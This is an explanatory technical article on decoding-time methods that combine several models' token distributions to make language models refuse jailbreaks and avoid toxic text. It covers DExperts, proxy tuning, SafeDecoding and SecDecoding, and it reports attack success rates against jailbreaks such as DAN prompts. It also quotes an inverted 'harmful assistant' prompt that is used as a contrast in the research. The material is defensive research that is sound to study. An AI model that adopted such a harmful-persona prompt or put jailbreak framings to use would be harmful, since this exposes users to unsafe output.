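# Combining several models' token distributions at decoding time to enforce safety

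## How a language model chooses its next token, and how several models can choose together

Decoding-time composition is a group of techniques for making a language model's output safer without changing the model. A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one. In decoding-time composition, a second model reads the same text, and a formula called the composition rule merges the two models' outputs into one distribution before the software picks. The second model might be a copy of the first with extra safety training, a much smaller model that reliably refuses harmful requests, a model trained on toxic text so that the formula can subtract its influence, or a classifier that scores unfinished answers.

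Retraining a model and blocking its harmful answers are more familiar options than composition. Retraining changes the model's weights. It adds no work when the model is used, but it requires computing power and access to the weights, and *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) described it as out of reach for most researchers as models grew. In blocking, a detector checks the finished answer and replaces it with a stock refusal if it finds harm. Composition keeps the weights and changes the answer while the model is writing it, so the result can be a milder answer or a refusal in the model's own words. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, also separates decoding from training and prompt writing.

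### From scores to a token

For each position the network computes one raw score, a logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(x) = exp(z(x)/T) / Σ exp(z(y)/T)

Here z(x) is the logit of token x, the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Because of the exponential, adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so several composition rules that are written as products of probabilities in papers are implemented as sums of logits in code.

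Suppose someone sends a harmful request and only four tokens can open the reply. The base model, whose output we want to make safer, assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "Sure", 0.15 to "I", 0.05 to "Sorry" and 0.10 to "The". These numbers are invented, but *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in the open chat model Vicuna-7B under a jailbreak, a prompt built to extract answers that a model would otherwise refuse. "Sure" was the dominant first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", the usual first words of a refusal, were still among the leading candidates. Every later token depends on the opening, and a reply that starts with agreement tends to go on agreeing.

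Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, so this base model would open with "Sure" every time. Sampling draws a token according to the probabilities and gives "Sure" with probability 0.7. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.93, while raising the temperature to 2 lowers it to 0.47. Operators often remove less likely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.8, only "Sure" and "I" remain here. A rule for combining models can therefore keep "Sorry" as an option if it is applied before this cut, but not if it works only on the tokens that remain.

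### Why the full distribution matters

Every composition rule needs the probability of the same token under each model involved, so models that split text into tokens differently need some translation first. Whoever hosts a model has all its probabilities, but a customer who uses it through a company's programming interface (API) gets a short list at best. OpenAI's API returns probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens, according to its reference page *Create chat completion*, and *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) reports the same limit for Google Gemini and DeepSeek. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned any log probabilities, and those that did returned between 5 and 20.

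Access to token log probabilities has narrowed. When Liu and colleagues steered a GPT-3 model in 2021, the API returned them for the 100 most likely tokens. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, they are available only for requests with reasoning effort set to "none". The documentation of AI SDK, a programming toolkit for calling models, lists them as unsupported from GPT-6 onwards.

The top 20 tokens are enough for some jobs. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) read off a model's probability of answering yes or no and lost almost nothing when limited to 20 tokens, because the verdict tokens were nearly always at the top of the list. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tracked a set of refusal and compliance words through whole responses. Only 2–3% of the refusal tokens appeared in the top 20, and the truncated signal had a near-zero or slightly negative correlation with the full one. Combining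 models for safety looks more like the second job, since the tokens that need a boost are often ones the base model ranks low. Customers can also add a fixed number to the logits of chosen tokens (OpenAI calls this setting "logit_bias"), but that number stays the same for the whole request, while a second model's output changes at every token. In practice, these methods are for companies that serve their own models and people who run models with downloadable weights.

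### Four families of rule

It helps to have a measure of disagreement first. KL divergence measures how far a distribution P departs from a distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence of P from Q is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as P puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under Q. It is infinite if a token has some probability under P but none under Q. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value. For example, suppose a safety-tuned copy of the base model gives the four openings probabilities of 0.05, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.05, in the same order as before. The divergence of the safety-tuned model from the base model is about 1.45 (with natural logarithms), mostly because "Sorry" is eleven times as likely under the safety-tuned model. The divergence of the base model from the safety-tuned model is about 1.67, mostly because of "Sure".

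B is the base model's distribution and S is the safety-tuned model's. In each rule below, Z is the number that makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

**Mixture.** This is a weighted average, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

M(x) = w · B(x) + (1 − w) · S(x)

A token the models disagree about stays likely as long as one of them gives it a high probability. Its combined probability can't fall below w · B(x), however small S(x) gets. Statisticians call this rule the linear opinion pool. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that no single member can veto an outcome, which is the weakness that matters for safety.

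**Product.** This rule multiplies, with the weights as exponents:

G(x) = B(x)^w · S(x)^(1−w) / Z

With equal weights, the product is a normalised geometric mean, so a low probability from either model sharply lowers the token's combined probability, and a zero removes the token. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5. The product comes to about 0.03, while a plain average would be about 0.25. Evidence from forecasting suggests that the product usually predicts real events better than the average does, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) tentatively attributes this to the product's greater sensitivity to low probabilities. This argument is about accuracy, and it applies to safety only if the model giving the low probability is the one worth trusting.

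KL divergence explains the contrast between the two rules. As *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) sets out, the mixture is the distribution from which the component models diverge least on average, so leaving out something that one of them favours costs a lot. The product minimises the average divergence in the other direction, its own divergence from the components, so the cost falls on including something that one of them disfavours. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, put both on one scale of generalised means, whose strictest end is the minimum:

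N(x) = min(B(x), S(x)) / Z

Before rescaling, a token is exactly as likely as the less favourable model makes it. (Chan and colleagues also show that applying such a rule token by token gives different results from applying it to whole texts.)

**Ratio of expert to anti-expert.** This family adds two helpers to the base model, an expert E trained towards the wanted behaviour and an anti-expert A trained towards the unwanted one:

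R(x) = B(x) · (E(x) / A(x))^α / Z

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. Liu and colleagues introduced this form for removing toxicity. Where the helpers agree, the ratio is close to 1 and the rule leaves the base model's choice unchanged. Where they disagree, the rule shifts the token's probability in the direction of the difference, and can move it beyond either helper's probability. This can go wrong with rare tokens. If the expert gives a token one chance in ten thousand and the anti-expert gives it one in a million, the ratio is 100, and at α = 2 the rule multiplies the token's probability by 10,000, although neither helper would plausibly have written it. Liu and colleagues guard against this by first limiting the candidates to the base model's top-k or top-p set.

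**Filtering by a score.** The helper need not be a language model. A classifier can rate each possible next token in context with a score g(x) between 0 and 1:

F(x) = B(x) · g(x) / Z

A stricter version deletes every token that scores below a threshold and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Wang and colleagues classify such methods as "guided decoding". A natural score is a value function, the probability that a partly written response will end up safe if the base model finishes it. The score can reduce a token's probability to zero, but it can do little to promote a token that the base model gives almost no probability. If no candidate passes the threshold, the system needs a fallback, such as going back a few tokens or refusing.

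### The four opening tokens, combined

Applied to the two distributions above with equal weights, the first rules give these results:

| Opening token | Base model | Safety-tuned model | Equal mixture | Normalised geometric mean | Normalised minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| "I" | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
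| "The" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Under the mixture, "Sure" is still the most likely token, so a greedy decoder would open with it, just as it would without the safety-tuned model. "Sorry" becomes the most likely token only when the safety-tuned model's weight exceeds about 0.57, and even at a weight of 0.9, a sampler would choose "Sure" more than 10% of the time.

The geometric mean puts "I" ahead, and the minimum puts it further ahead, at 0.15 against 0.05 for each of the others before rescaling. Neither rule ranks "Sorry" above "Sure", even though the safety-tuned model gives "Sorry" more than half of the probability. Products and minimums treat the two models symmetrically, so the base model's low probability for "Sorry" holds down the refusal just as the safety-tuned model's low probability for "Sure" holds down the compliance. Both rules favor "I" because neither model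 gives it a very low probability. But "I" can lead to "I can't help with that" or to "I can show you how", so whether the response is a refusal depends a good deal on the second and third tokens.

The four minimums add up to 0.30 before rescaling. This sum measures how much the two distributions overlap, and it would be 1 if they were identical. Rescaling removes this information. A system could instead treat a small overlap as a reason to abstain, which means returning no answer.

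In this example of the ratio rule, the safety-tuned model is the expert, and the base model also serves as the anti-expert. At α = 0.5 the formula reduces to the geometric mean in the table, and at α = 1 it returns the safety-tuned model's distribution unchanged. At α = 2 it exaggerates the difference between the two models, giving "Sorry" 0.88, "I" 0.12 and "Sure" about 0.0005. This makes "Sure" very unlikely on a harmful request, but on a harmless one it would also amplify any small excess of caution in the safety-tuned model.

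For filtering, suppose a classifier scores the opening tokens 0.1 for "Sure", 0.8 for "I", 0.95 for "Sorry" and 0.4 for "The". A threshold of 0.5 leaves only "I" and "Sorry", whose probabilities are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25. Although the classifier scores "Sorry" higher, "I" is still three times as likely to be chosen, because filtering keeps the base model's relative probabilities for the remaining tokens.

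### How researchers measure the result

The main figure usually reported is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests to which the system gives a response that counts as harmful or as not refused. This definition causes problems because the two criteria require different tests.

Phrase matching searches a response for stock refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counts everything else as a successful attack. The version in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) has 30 phrases and also requires a successful attack to have at least ten characters. Phrase matching is instant and free, which matters with some 215,000 responses to grade. But it counts a response that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and a refusal in unusual words as a success. The first error is a particular concern with decoding methods, since many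 of them work by making "Sorry" or "I cannot" more likely at the start of a response, and the program looks for such phrases.

The alternative is a judge, a second language model or a trained classifier that reads the response and rates its harm. Xu and colleagues report both measures, using GPT-4 to score harm from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), and the two can give conflicting results. In one of their tests, a defence split the words of the prompt into unusual tokens before Llama 2, an open chat model from Meta, answered it. Phrase matching gave an attack success rate of 40%, but the average harm score was 1.16, so many of the responses counted as successes were probably harmless or off the subject.

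Judges disagree with each other too. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic evaluators on the same outputs from two Llama models. One of the researchers had labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand and found 48 successful attacks. Phrase matching missed 7 of those and flagged 27 responses that the researcher had not. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 58 responses, but only 13 of them matched the human labels, and many of the rest were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A GPT-4o judge with written criteria and a yes-or-no answer came closest to the human labels. The cutoff on a rating scale also affected the results. With the same 1-to-5 ratings, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Two evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable.

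A single annotator's labels are an imperfect reference point, but the results from Wan and colleagues give a rough sense of scale. All eight evaluators scored a highly effective attack at least 58 points above a weak one. A fall from 90% to 5% should therefore hold up under a different evaluator, whereas a lead of two or three points between defences might not.

A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate needs to be reported alongside a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers measure over-refusal directly, as the share of harmless prompts refused, or indirectly, through a drop in helpfulness scores. For example, when Xu and colleagues had Llama 2 check its own finished answers for harm, its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of instruction following, fell from 6.38 to 1.31, apparently because the check kept flagging harmless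 answers.

The token-time ratio measures how much a defence slows generation. It is the average time per generated token with the defence divided by the average time without it, so 1.0 means no slowdown. Xu and colleagues defined it per token because defences change the length of answers, and a system that gave short refusals would otherwise look fast. Later work such as *MirrorShield* (2025) adopted the same formula. Running a second model of equal size after the first at every step would raise the ratio to about 2, and most designs try to avoid this by using a smaller second model or running it for only a few tokens. The ratio leaves out the memory that a second model occupies and the cost of training it.

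## DExperts and contrastive decoding: adding a good model and subtracting a bad one

The ratio rule in the previous section comes from DExperts, a system that Liu and colleagues built in 2021 to stop the language model GPT-2 from writing toxic text. Three models read the text so far at every step. The base model produces logits z, an expert trained on inoffensive comments produces z⁺, and an anti-expert trained on toxic comments produces z⁻. The rule adds the difference between the two helpers to the base model's logits:

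P = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

This is equivalent to the ratio rule. Exponentiating one token's combined logit gives exp(z(x)) · (exp(z⁺(x)) / exp(z⁻(x)))^α. Each exponential equals the corresponding model's probability for x times a constant that is the same for every token, so the constants cancel when softmax normalizes. The result is B(x) · (E(x) / A(x))^α / Z, the formula given earlier.

In the four-token example, let the safety-tuned model be the expert, and add an anti-expert that nearly always complies. With α = 1:

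| Opening token | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| "I" | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 4.4 | 0.31 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 27.5 | 0.65 |
| "The" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.05 to about 0.65, making it the most likely opening, which it was not under the equal mixture, the geometric mean or the minimum. It is also higher than the expert's 0.55, because the anti-expert refuses even less often than the base model.

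### Rare tokens and the cut-off

The result depends heavily on the anti-expert's probability for "Sorry", which is small and in the denominator. If it were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the result would be about 0.95. For much rarer tokens, the ratio can take almost any value.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in its simplest form in *Contrastive Decoding*, which aimed to improve prose rather than safety. Small models repeat themselves and go off topic more than large ones, so the method scores each token by the log of its probability under a large model minus the log of its probability under a small "amateur" model. In one example, a sensible continuation was "1961", but "NetMessage" scored highest. The large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion and the small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion, a ratio of about 37,500.

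To fix this, contrastive decoding discards every token with less than a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token, and compares ratios only among the rest. This also prevents the opposite error. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its ratio is close to 1 and a bad continuation could have a higher one, but the cut-off leaves "orn" as the only candidate.

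DExperts is less exposed because the base model's own probability stays in the product. A token with a base probability of 3 in a billion and a ratio of 37,500 gets a weight of about 0.0001 at α = 1. But at α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues chose for toxicity, its weight is about 4, while a base probability can't exceed 1. Their restriction of the candidates to the base model's top-p tokens, with p = 0.9, matters in such cases.

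This safeguard can rule out the start of a refusal. In the four-token example, "Sure", "I" and "The" already add up to 0.95, so a top-p cut at 0.9 removes "Sorry" before the helpers can affect it. Li and colleagues' threshold, 0.07 here, would remove it too. The rule then gives "I" a probability of 0.88, and the reply may or may not turn into a refusal. A cut-off like this does little harm when the aim is to avoid an insult, since the base model usually ranks plenty of harmless words highly. It is a bigger problem when the base model ranks the safe answer low.

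### The toxicity results of 2021

Liu and colleagues made their helper models by training GPT-2 further on online comments that human annotators had rated, about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic. They prompted GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with 10,000 harmless sentence openings, drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, and scored them with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google. The second column below is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, and lower values indicate more fluent text.

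| System | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.094 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 | – |
| Anti-expert only, no separate expert | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.334 |

The expert was almost as toxic as GPT-2 when it wrote on its own, although its training data contained nothing that any annotator had marked as toxic, so the benefit comes from the contrast between the two helpers. Helpers a sixth of the base model's size reduced toxicity just as much but made the text somewhat less fluent. Three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments was enough to bring toxicity down to roughly the level of the best earlier method. When human raters compared the steered text with GPT-2's, they more often judged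 the steered text less toxic, and they found the two equally fluent.

These are results for a model that could only continue text, on prompts that nobody had designed to cause trouble.

### A replication and its claim of brittleness

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Small as the base model and the small helpers that Liu and colleagues had released, drawing one continuation per prompt. DExperts reduced the share of outputs that reached the toxicity threshold from 4.2% to zero. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written prompts that express prejudice against minority groups without using slurs, 98.5% of the steered outputs stayed below the threshold, and Surana and colleagues concluded that DExperts is brittle against implicit hate speech.

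The gap between the 4.2% baseline and the 52% from 2021 could be due entirely to how toxicity is counted. The older figure is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. At an average rate of 4.2% per continuation, that share could be as high as 66%.

The brittleness claim needs a baseline that is missing, namely how often GPT-2 Small produces toxic text on ToxiGen without steering. That rate may well be very high, because the prompts are strings of hateful statements and a plain language model tends to add another. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that untuned versions of Llama 2 produced toxic continuations on ToxiGen 67% to 70% of the time. Those are different and much larger models, so the comparison is loose. Still, if GPT-2 Small has a rate anywhere near that, a failure rate of 1.5% with steering is a bigger achievement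 than the drop from 4.2% to zero that Surana and colleagues count as a complete success.

They also don't report how many prompts they used. With 200 in each set, 1.5% would be three outputs, and a difference between three and zero could easily be chance. The perfect score suggests a fairly small sample. The 2021 figures for small helpers imply that at least 0.5% of continuations fail. At that rate, a few thousand prompts would almost certainly produce some failures, unless changing the base model made a large difference.

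The ToxiGen outputs could run to 30 tokens instead of 20, which left more room for toxic text. But Perspective API is poor at spotting implicit hate, as Surana and colleagues acknowledge, so the true failure rate could be well above 1.5%. They lowered α from 2.0 to 1.5 and added a penalty on repeated words because the steered text had become repetitive, but they list that penalty only for the DExperts runs and report no measure of fluency. On this evidence, DExperts clearly reduces toxicity in GPT-2 Small, but it is still unknown whether it handles implicit hate worse than open abuse.

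Surana and colleagues also measured an oddly large slowdown, from about 0.2 seconds per generation without DExperts to 2.0 seconds with it. Running three models of equal size one after another should take about three times as long as running one, plus a little for combining the logits. In 2021 the ratio was 3.6 with large helpers and 2.0 with small ones. The tenfold slowdown therefore probably comes from the implementation. Surana and colleagues had trouble fitting three models into GPU memory, and moving models in and out would be slow. Or the code may have reprocessed the whole text for every new token instead of storing earlier results, but the paper doesn't provide enough detail to tell.

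On ToxiGen the time rose again, to 3.2 seconds. Surana and colleagues read this as a "double penalty", in which the system uses more computation on difficult prompts and still fails. But DExperts does the same arithmetic for every token, however difficult the prompt is. Going from 20 tokens to 30 would by itself raise the time from 2.0 seconds to 3.0, and longer prompts could explain the rest.

### Steering a large model with two small ones

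DExperts had already worked with helpers smaller than the base model. In their 2024 work, Liu, Han and colleagues took this much further with a method they call proxy tuning. The expert is a small model after chat training, the anti-expert is the same small model before it, and the base model is a large one that has had no chat training. The rule is that of DExperts with α = 1:

logits = large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned)

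The bracket contains what chat training changed in the small model, and the rule applies that change to the large one. Rearranging the terms gives small tuned + (large untuned − small untuned). In this form, the rule starts from a small chat model and adds the benefit of size. The new bracket is the same large-minus-small contrast that Li and colleagues used.

Proxy tuning with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models as helpers cut toxic output on ToxiGen from 70.4% to 0.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 67.4% to zero for the 70-billion one. The small chat model was also at zero, so the large models nearly matched its behaviour on this test. Averaged over tests of instruction following, maths, toxicity and truthfulness, proxy tuning closed 91% of the gap between the untuned 13B model and Meta's chat version, and 88% of the gap at 70B. On open-ended questions that invite common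 misconceptions, the steered 70B model gave truthful answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for Meta's 70B chat model.

Proxy tuning was weakest on maths. The steered 70B model solved 32.0% of a set of word problems, compared with 23.0% for the small chat model and 51.8% for the 70B chat model, so proxy tuning closed only about half of the gap. A pair of small models can transfer a behaviour such as refusing or working step by step, but it is less clear that they can transfer a skill that the small model never learned well.

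Proxy tuning also avoids the problem of the missing "Sorry", because it applies no cut-off to the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues steered large models with a small model trained to put its final answer to a maths problem after four hash signs. The steered models did so in more than 99.7% of cases, although the untuned models would hardly ever write that. Rare tokens are a smaller risk here than in the 2021 system, since α is 1 and greedy decoding always picks the top token.

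The helpers and the large model must share a vocabulary, and the small model must be well trained. With a 70B model, the two helpers increase the number of parameters run at each step by a fifth. ToxiGen is also a mild test by the standards of later work, because its prompts invite hateful text but were not written to defeat the defence.

### Two prompts instead of two models

A single model can serve as both the good and the bad model if it processes the request twice, once after an instruction to be safe and once after an instruction to be harmful. Two methods from 2024, Instructive Decoding and ROSE, used handwritten instructions. In *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) optimised the instructions instead. They started with a standard safety prompt and an inverted one ("You are a helpless, threatful and harmful assistant"), converted both into the vectors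 that the model uses internally for words, and adjusted those vectors by training. One set of vectors was trained to make the model refuse harmful requests and the other to make it comply, while both had to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. Training used 600 responses to 200 instructions and took under three minutes per model.

The combined logits are the safe version's minus α times the harmful version's, with α around 0.5. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this on seven models and five sets of harmful requests in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2026), the conference version of the same work. ChatGPT judged the responses. On average, 71.4% of responses were harmless with an ordinary safety prompt, 84.4% with handwritten opposite prompts and 92.4% with the optimised pair. Models with little safety training gained most.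 Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models already refused 98% to 100% of the requests, so they had almost no room to improve.

In their most informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed each prompt in turn. When they kept the harmful prompt but replaced the safe one with no prompt, the share of harmless responses from two models without safety training fell to between 10% and 23%, which was worse than using a plain safety prompt and no subtraction. This happens because, if both versions of the model favor complying, their logits are similar, and subtracting half of one from the other leaves roughly half of the original logits. The ranking of tokens hardly changes, so greedy decoding still opens with "Sure". Keeping the safe prompt and dropping the harmful one worked much better, with harmless shares between 68% and 98%.

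Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2021 when they also used DExperts to turn negative passages positive. With both an expert and an anti-expert, 36% of the continuations were positive, compared with 4% when they used only an anti-expert trained on negative text. Subtracting a bad model works when the base model already ranks good alternatives near the top, as GPT-2 did with toxicity, but otherwise something else has to supply them.

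Zhang and colleagues found that safety rose and then fell as they increased α, the strength of the subtraction, because a large α also suppresses sensible tokens that both versions favour. Zhao and colleagues cut the success rates of two handwritten jailbreaks on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, from 78% to 23% for one and from 41% to 2% for the other. The method needs no second model in memory, but the model has to process two inputs for every token.

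### Subtracting only where the harmful model leads

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SafeInfer*, changed what gets subtracted. They trained a copy of the base model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then merged its distribution H with the base model's own distribution M by taking the larger of the two probabilities for each token:

C(x) = max(M(x), H(x)) / Z

The system subtracts λ times C from M, where λ is 0.99. For tokens that the base model gives more probability than the harmful model does, C is a rescaled copy of M, so the subtraction reduces their scores by the same factor and keeps their order. If the harmful model gives a token more probability, the subtraction is larger and the token drops in the ranking. In the four-token example, this happens only to "Sure", which falls to the bottom, and greedy decoding starts with "I".

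This design avoids the NetMessage problem, because a token doesn't score higher for being extremely rare in the harmful model. But it also has no expert to raise the probability of "Sorry" above that of "I". SafeInfer partly makes up for this by averaging the model's internal activations over examples of harmful questions with safe answers, then adding the result to one of the early layers as the model generates text.

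On harmful questions put directly to Llama 2's 7B chat model, with GPT-4 judging the answers, the attack success rate fell from 20.0% to 2.7% for AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, and from 49.1% to 3.6% for HEx-PHI, another such set. Most of the drop came from the subtraction, which alone lowered the rates to 1.9% and 5.5%, while the activation step alone lowered them only to 14.6% and 23.6%. Over-refusal rose slightly, from 17.8% to 20.1%.

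Mistral was harder to protect. Its rate fell from 65.0% to 21.5% on AdvBench and from 72.4% to 48.3% on a set of technology-related requests. The results on HarmEval, a benchmark of about 550 questions that Banerjee and colleagues wrote, deserve less weight. They took the training questions for the harmful model and the examples for the activation step from the same benchmark, so the fall from 21.6% to 1.1% on Llama 2 is hard to interpret.

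### Changing the strength at every token

All of these systems fix the strength of the correction in advance, so a setting strong enough to stop a jailbreak also distorts ordinary answers. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the strength vary. Like proxy tuning, it adds the difference between two small models' logits to those of a large model. But its expert is a small chat model with extra safety training on 36 harmful and 18 harmless prompts, and its anti-expert is the same model without that training.

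The idea came from cases where a safety-trained model still complied with a jailbreak. Even then, it gave refusal words more probability in the first five tokens than it had before safety training. The small expert may therefore be too weak to refuse on its own, even though the difference between the two small models still makes refusal more likely. Multiplying that difference by a large number can be enough to change the answer to a refusal.

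The strength at token t is:

α(t) = 10 · (1 − exp(−10·d)) · exp(−0.05·(t − 1))

Here d is the sum of the absolute differences between the two small models' probabilities for a fixed list of words that tend to open refusals or agreements, leaving out words that are very unlikely under both models. If the probabilities match, d is zero and the large model's distribution is unchanged. At the first token, a d of 0.01 gives an α of about 1, and a d of 0.5 gives nearly 10. The last factor shrinks the correction to less than a tenth of its initial strength by token 50. An α of 10 has a drastic effect, since a token only twice as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert has its weight multiplied by 1,024. SecDecoding has no cut-off on candidates, so it relies on α being small whenever the request is harmless.

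Wang and colleagues tested four large models with helpers of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Other developers had removed the safety training from three of the large models. The first two columns of results are averages over seven kinds of jailbreak. The last two cover DAN, a family of handwritten role-play prompts that circulated online.

| Large model | Seven attacks, no defence | Seven attacks, SecDecoding | DAN, no defence | DAN, SecDecoding |
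|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 1% | 85% | 28% |
| Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 88% | 8% | 93% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% | 86% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B, uncensored | 90% | 12% | 97% | 44% |

The drop is too large to be a measurement artifact, but the very low figures need some caution. Wang and colleagues generated only 32 tokens per answer and graded them by phrase matching. Many of the refusal phrases are also on the list of words that sets α, so the method promotes the same openings that are graded as refusals. Grading such short answers also misses any compliance that comes later, when the correction has mostly faded. A judge that read full-length answers would show how much of the improvement is real.

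Ordinary performance held up well on Qwen2-7B. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 64.0 before and 64.3 after. The uncensored Llama models lost more. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, the 8B model fell from 51.9 to 43.2 and the 70B model from 66.2 to 54.4. None of the helpfulness tests specifically measured over-refusal.

Adding the two small models slowed the 72B Qwen model from 3.7 to 2.5 tokens per second, so each token took about 1.5 times as long. The 70B Llama model slowed from 7.2 to 2.3 tokens per second, so each token took about 3.1 times as long, even though its helper models were smaller. As in the GPT-2 replication, parameter count predicted the slowdown poorly.

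Wang and colleagues recovered the lost time with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The small expert, which is already running, can do the drafting. This brought the Qwen model to 5.6 tokens per second and the Llama model back to 7.2. The advertised 1.5-times speedup is SecDecoding's result on Qwen, relative to an undefended model that generates one token at a time. An operator who already uses speculative decoding would start from a faster baseline, so the defence would probably still slow generation.

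## SafeDecoding: mixing in a safety-tuned copy for the first tokens

SafeDecoding, which Xu and colleagues published in 2024, corrects only the first two tokens, whereas SecDecoding's correction fades over about 50. The correction uses a copy of the base model with a little extra safety training, and the base model generates the rest of the response alone.

### Training the copy

Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. The base model answered each query twice, and GPT-4 picked out the clear refusals, which left at most 72 query-refusal pairs. Training the copy, called the expert, on these pairs took less than a minute. The training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, so the expert takes up little memory beyond what the base model already needs.

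The refusals had to match the base model's usual wording, because answers in public datasets are worded differently and training on them shifts the probabilities of the first tokens a lot. The two models would then have few likely tokens in common, and the combined system might pick a token that is ungrammatical or makes no sense in context.

### The rule, step by step

For each of the first two tokens, the system lists the k most likely tokens under each model, using the smallest k at which the two lists share at least c tokens. Xu and colleagues set c to 5. The shared tokens are the candidates, and each gets a score:

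s(x) = p(x) + α · (p′(x) − p(x))

Here p is the base model's distribution, p′ is the expert's, and α is 3.

In the four-token example, the base model ranks "Sorry" last, so it doesn't appear in both lists until k reaches 4. With c at 2, the search would stop at k = 3 and leave "Sorry" out, but with c at 3 or 4 it would include all four tokens. The search is still less strict than the top-p cut in DExperts, which removed "Sorry" before the helpers could affect it. On Vicuna, attack success fell as c rose and levelled off once c reached about 7, slightly above the value Xu and colleagues chose.

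With all four tokens as candidates and α = 3, the scores are:

| Opening token | Base model | Expert | Score | Negatives set to 0, rescaled | Softmax of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.05 | −1.25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| "I" | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| "The" | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.12 |

If α is between 0 and 1, the rule is an ordinary mixture in which the base model has weight 1 − α. At α = 1 it returns the expert's distribution, and at α = 3 it goes past the expert by twice the difference between the two models. The score at α = 3 is 3p′ − 2p, which is negative for any token whose probability under the expert is less than two-thirds of its probability under the base model.

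A probability can't be negative, so the system has to turn these scores into a distribution. Xu and colleagues say only that they normalise the scores to add up to 1. Dividing by the total would change nothing, because the scores already add up to 1, with "Sorry" at 1.55 and "Sure" at −1.25. The last two columns of the table show two options that would work. One sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest. The other is softmax, which Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) give as an example when they describe the method in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*.

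The choice makes no difference to greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used in their main tests, because "Sorry" has the highest score either way. It matters for sampling, where softmax would work badly. If both models are certain of the same token on a harmless request, that token scores 1 and the other four candidates score about 0, so softmax would give it a probability of only 40%. When Xu and colleagues tried top-p sampling on Vicuna, attack success rose a little as p increased. They attributed this to the sampler occasionally drawing a harmful token that the rule had made less likely.

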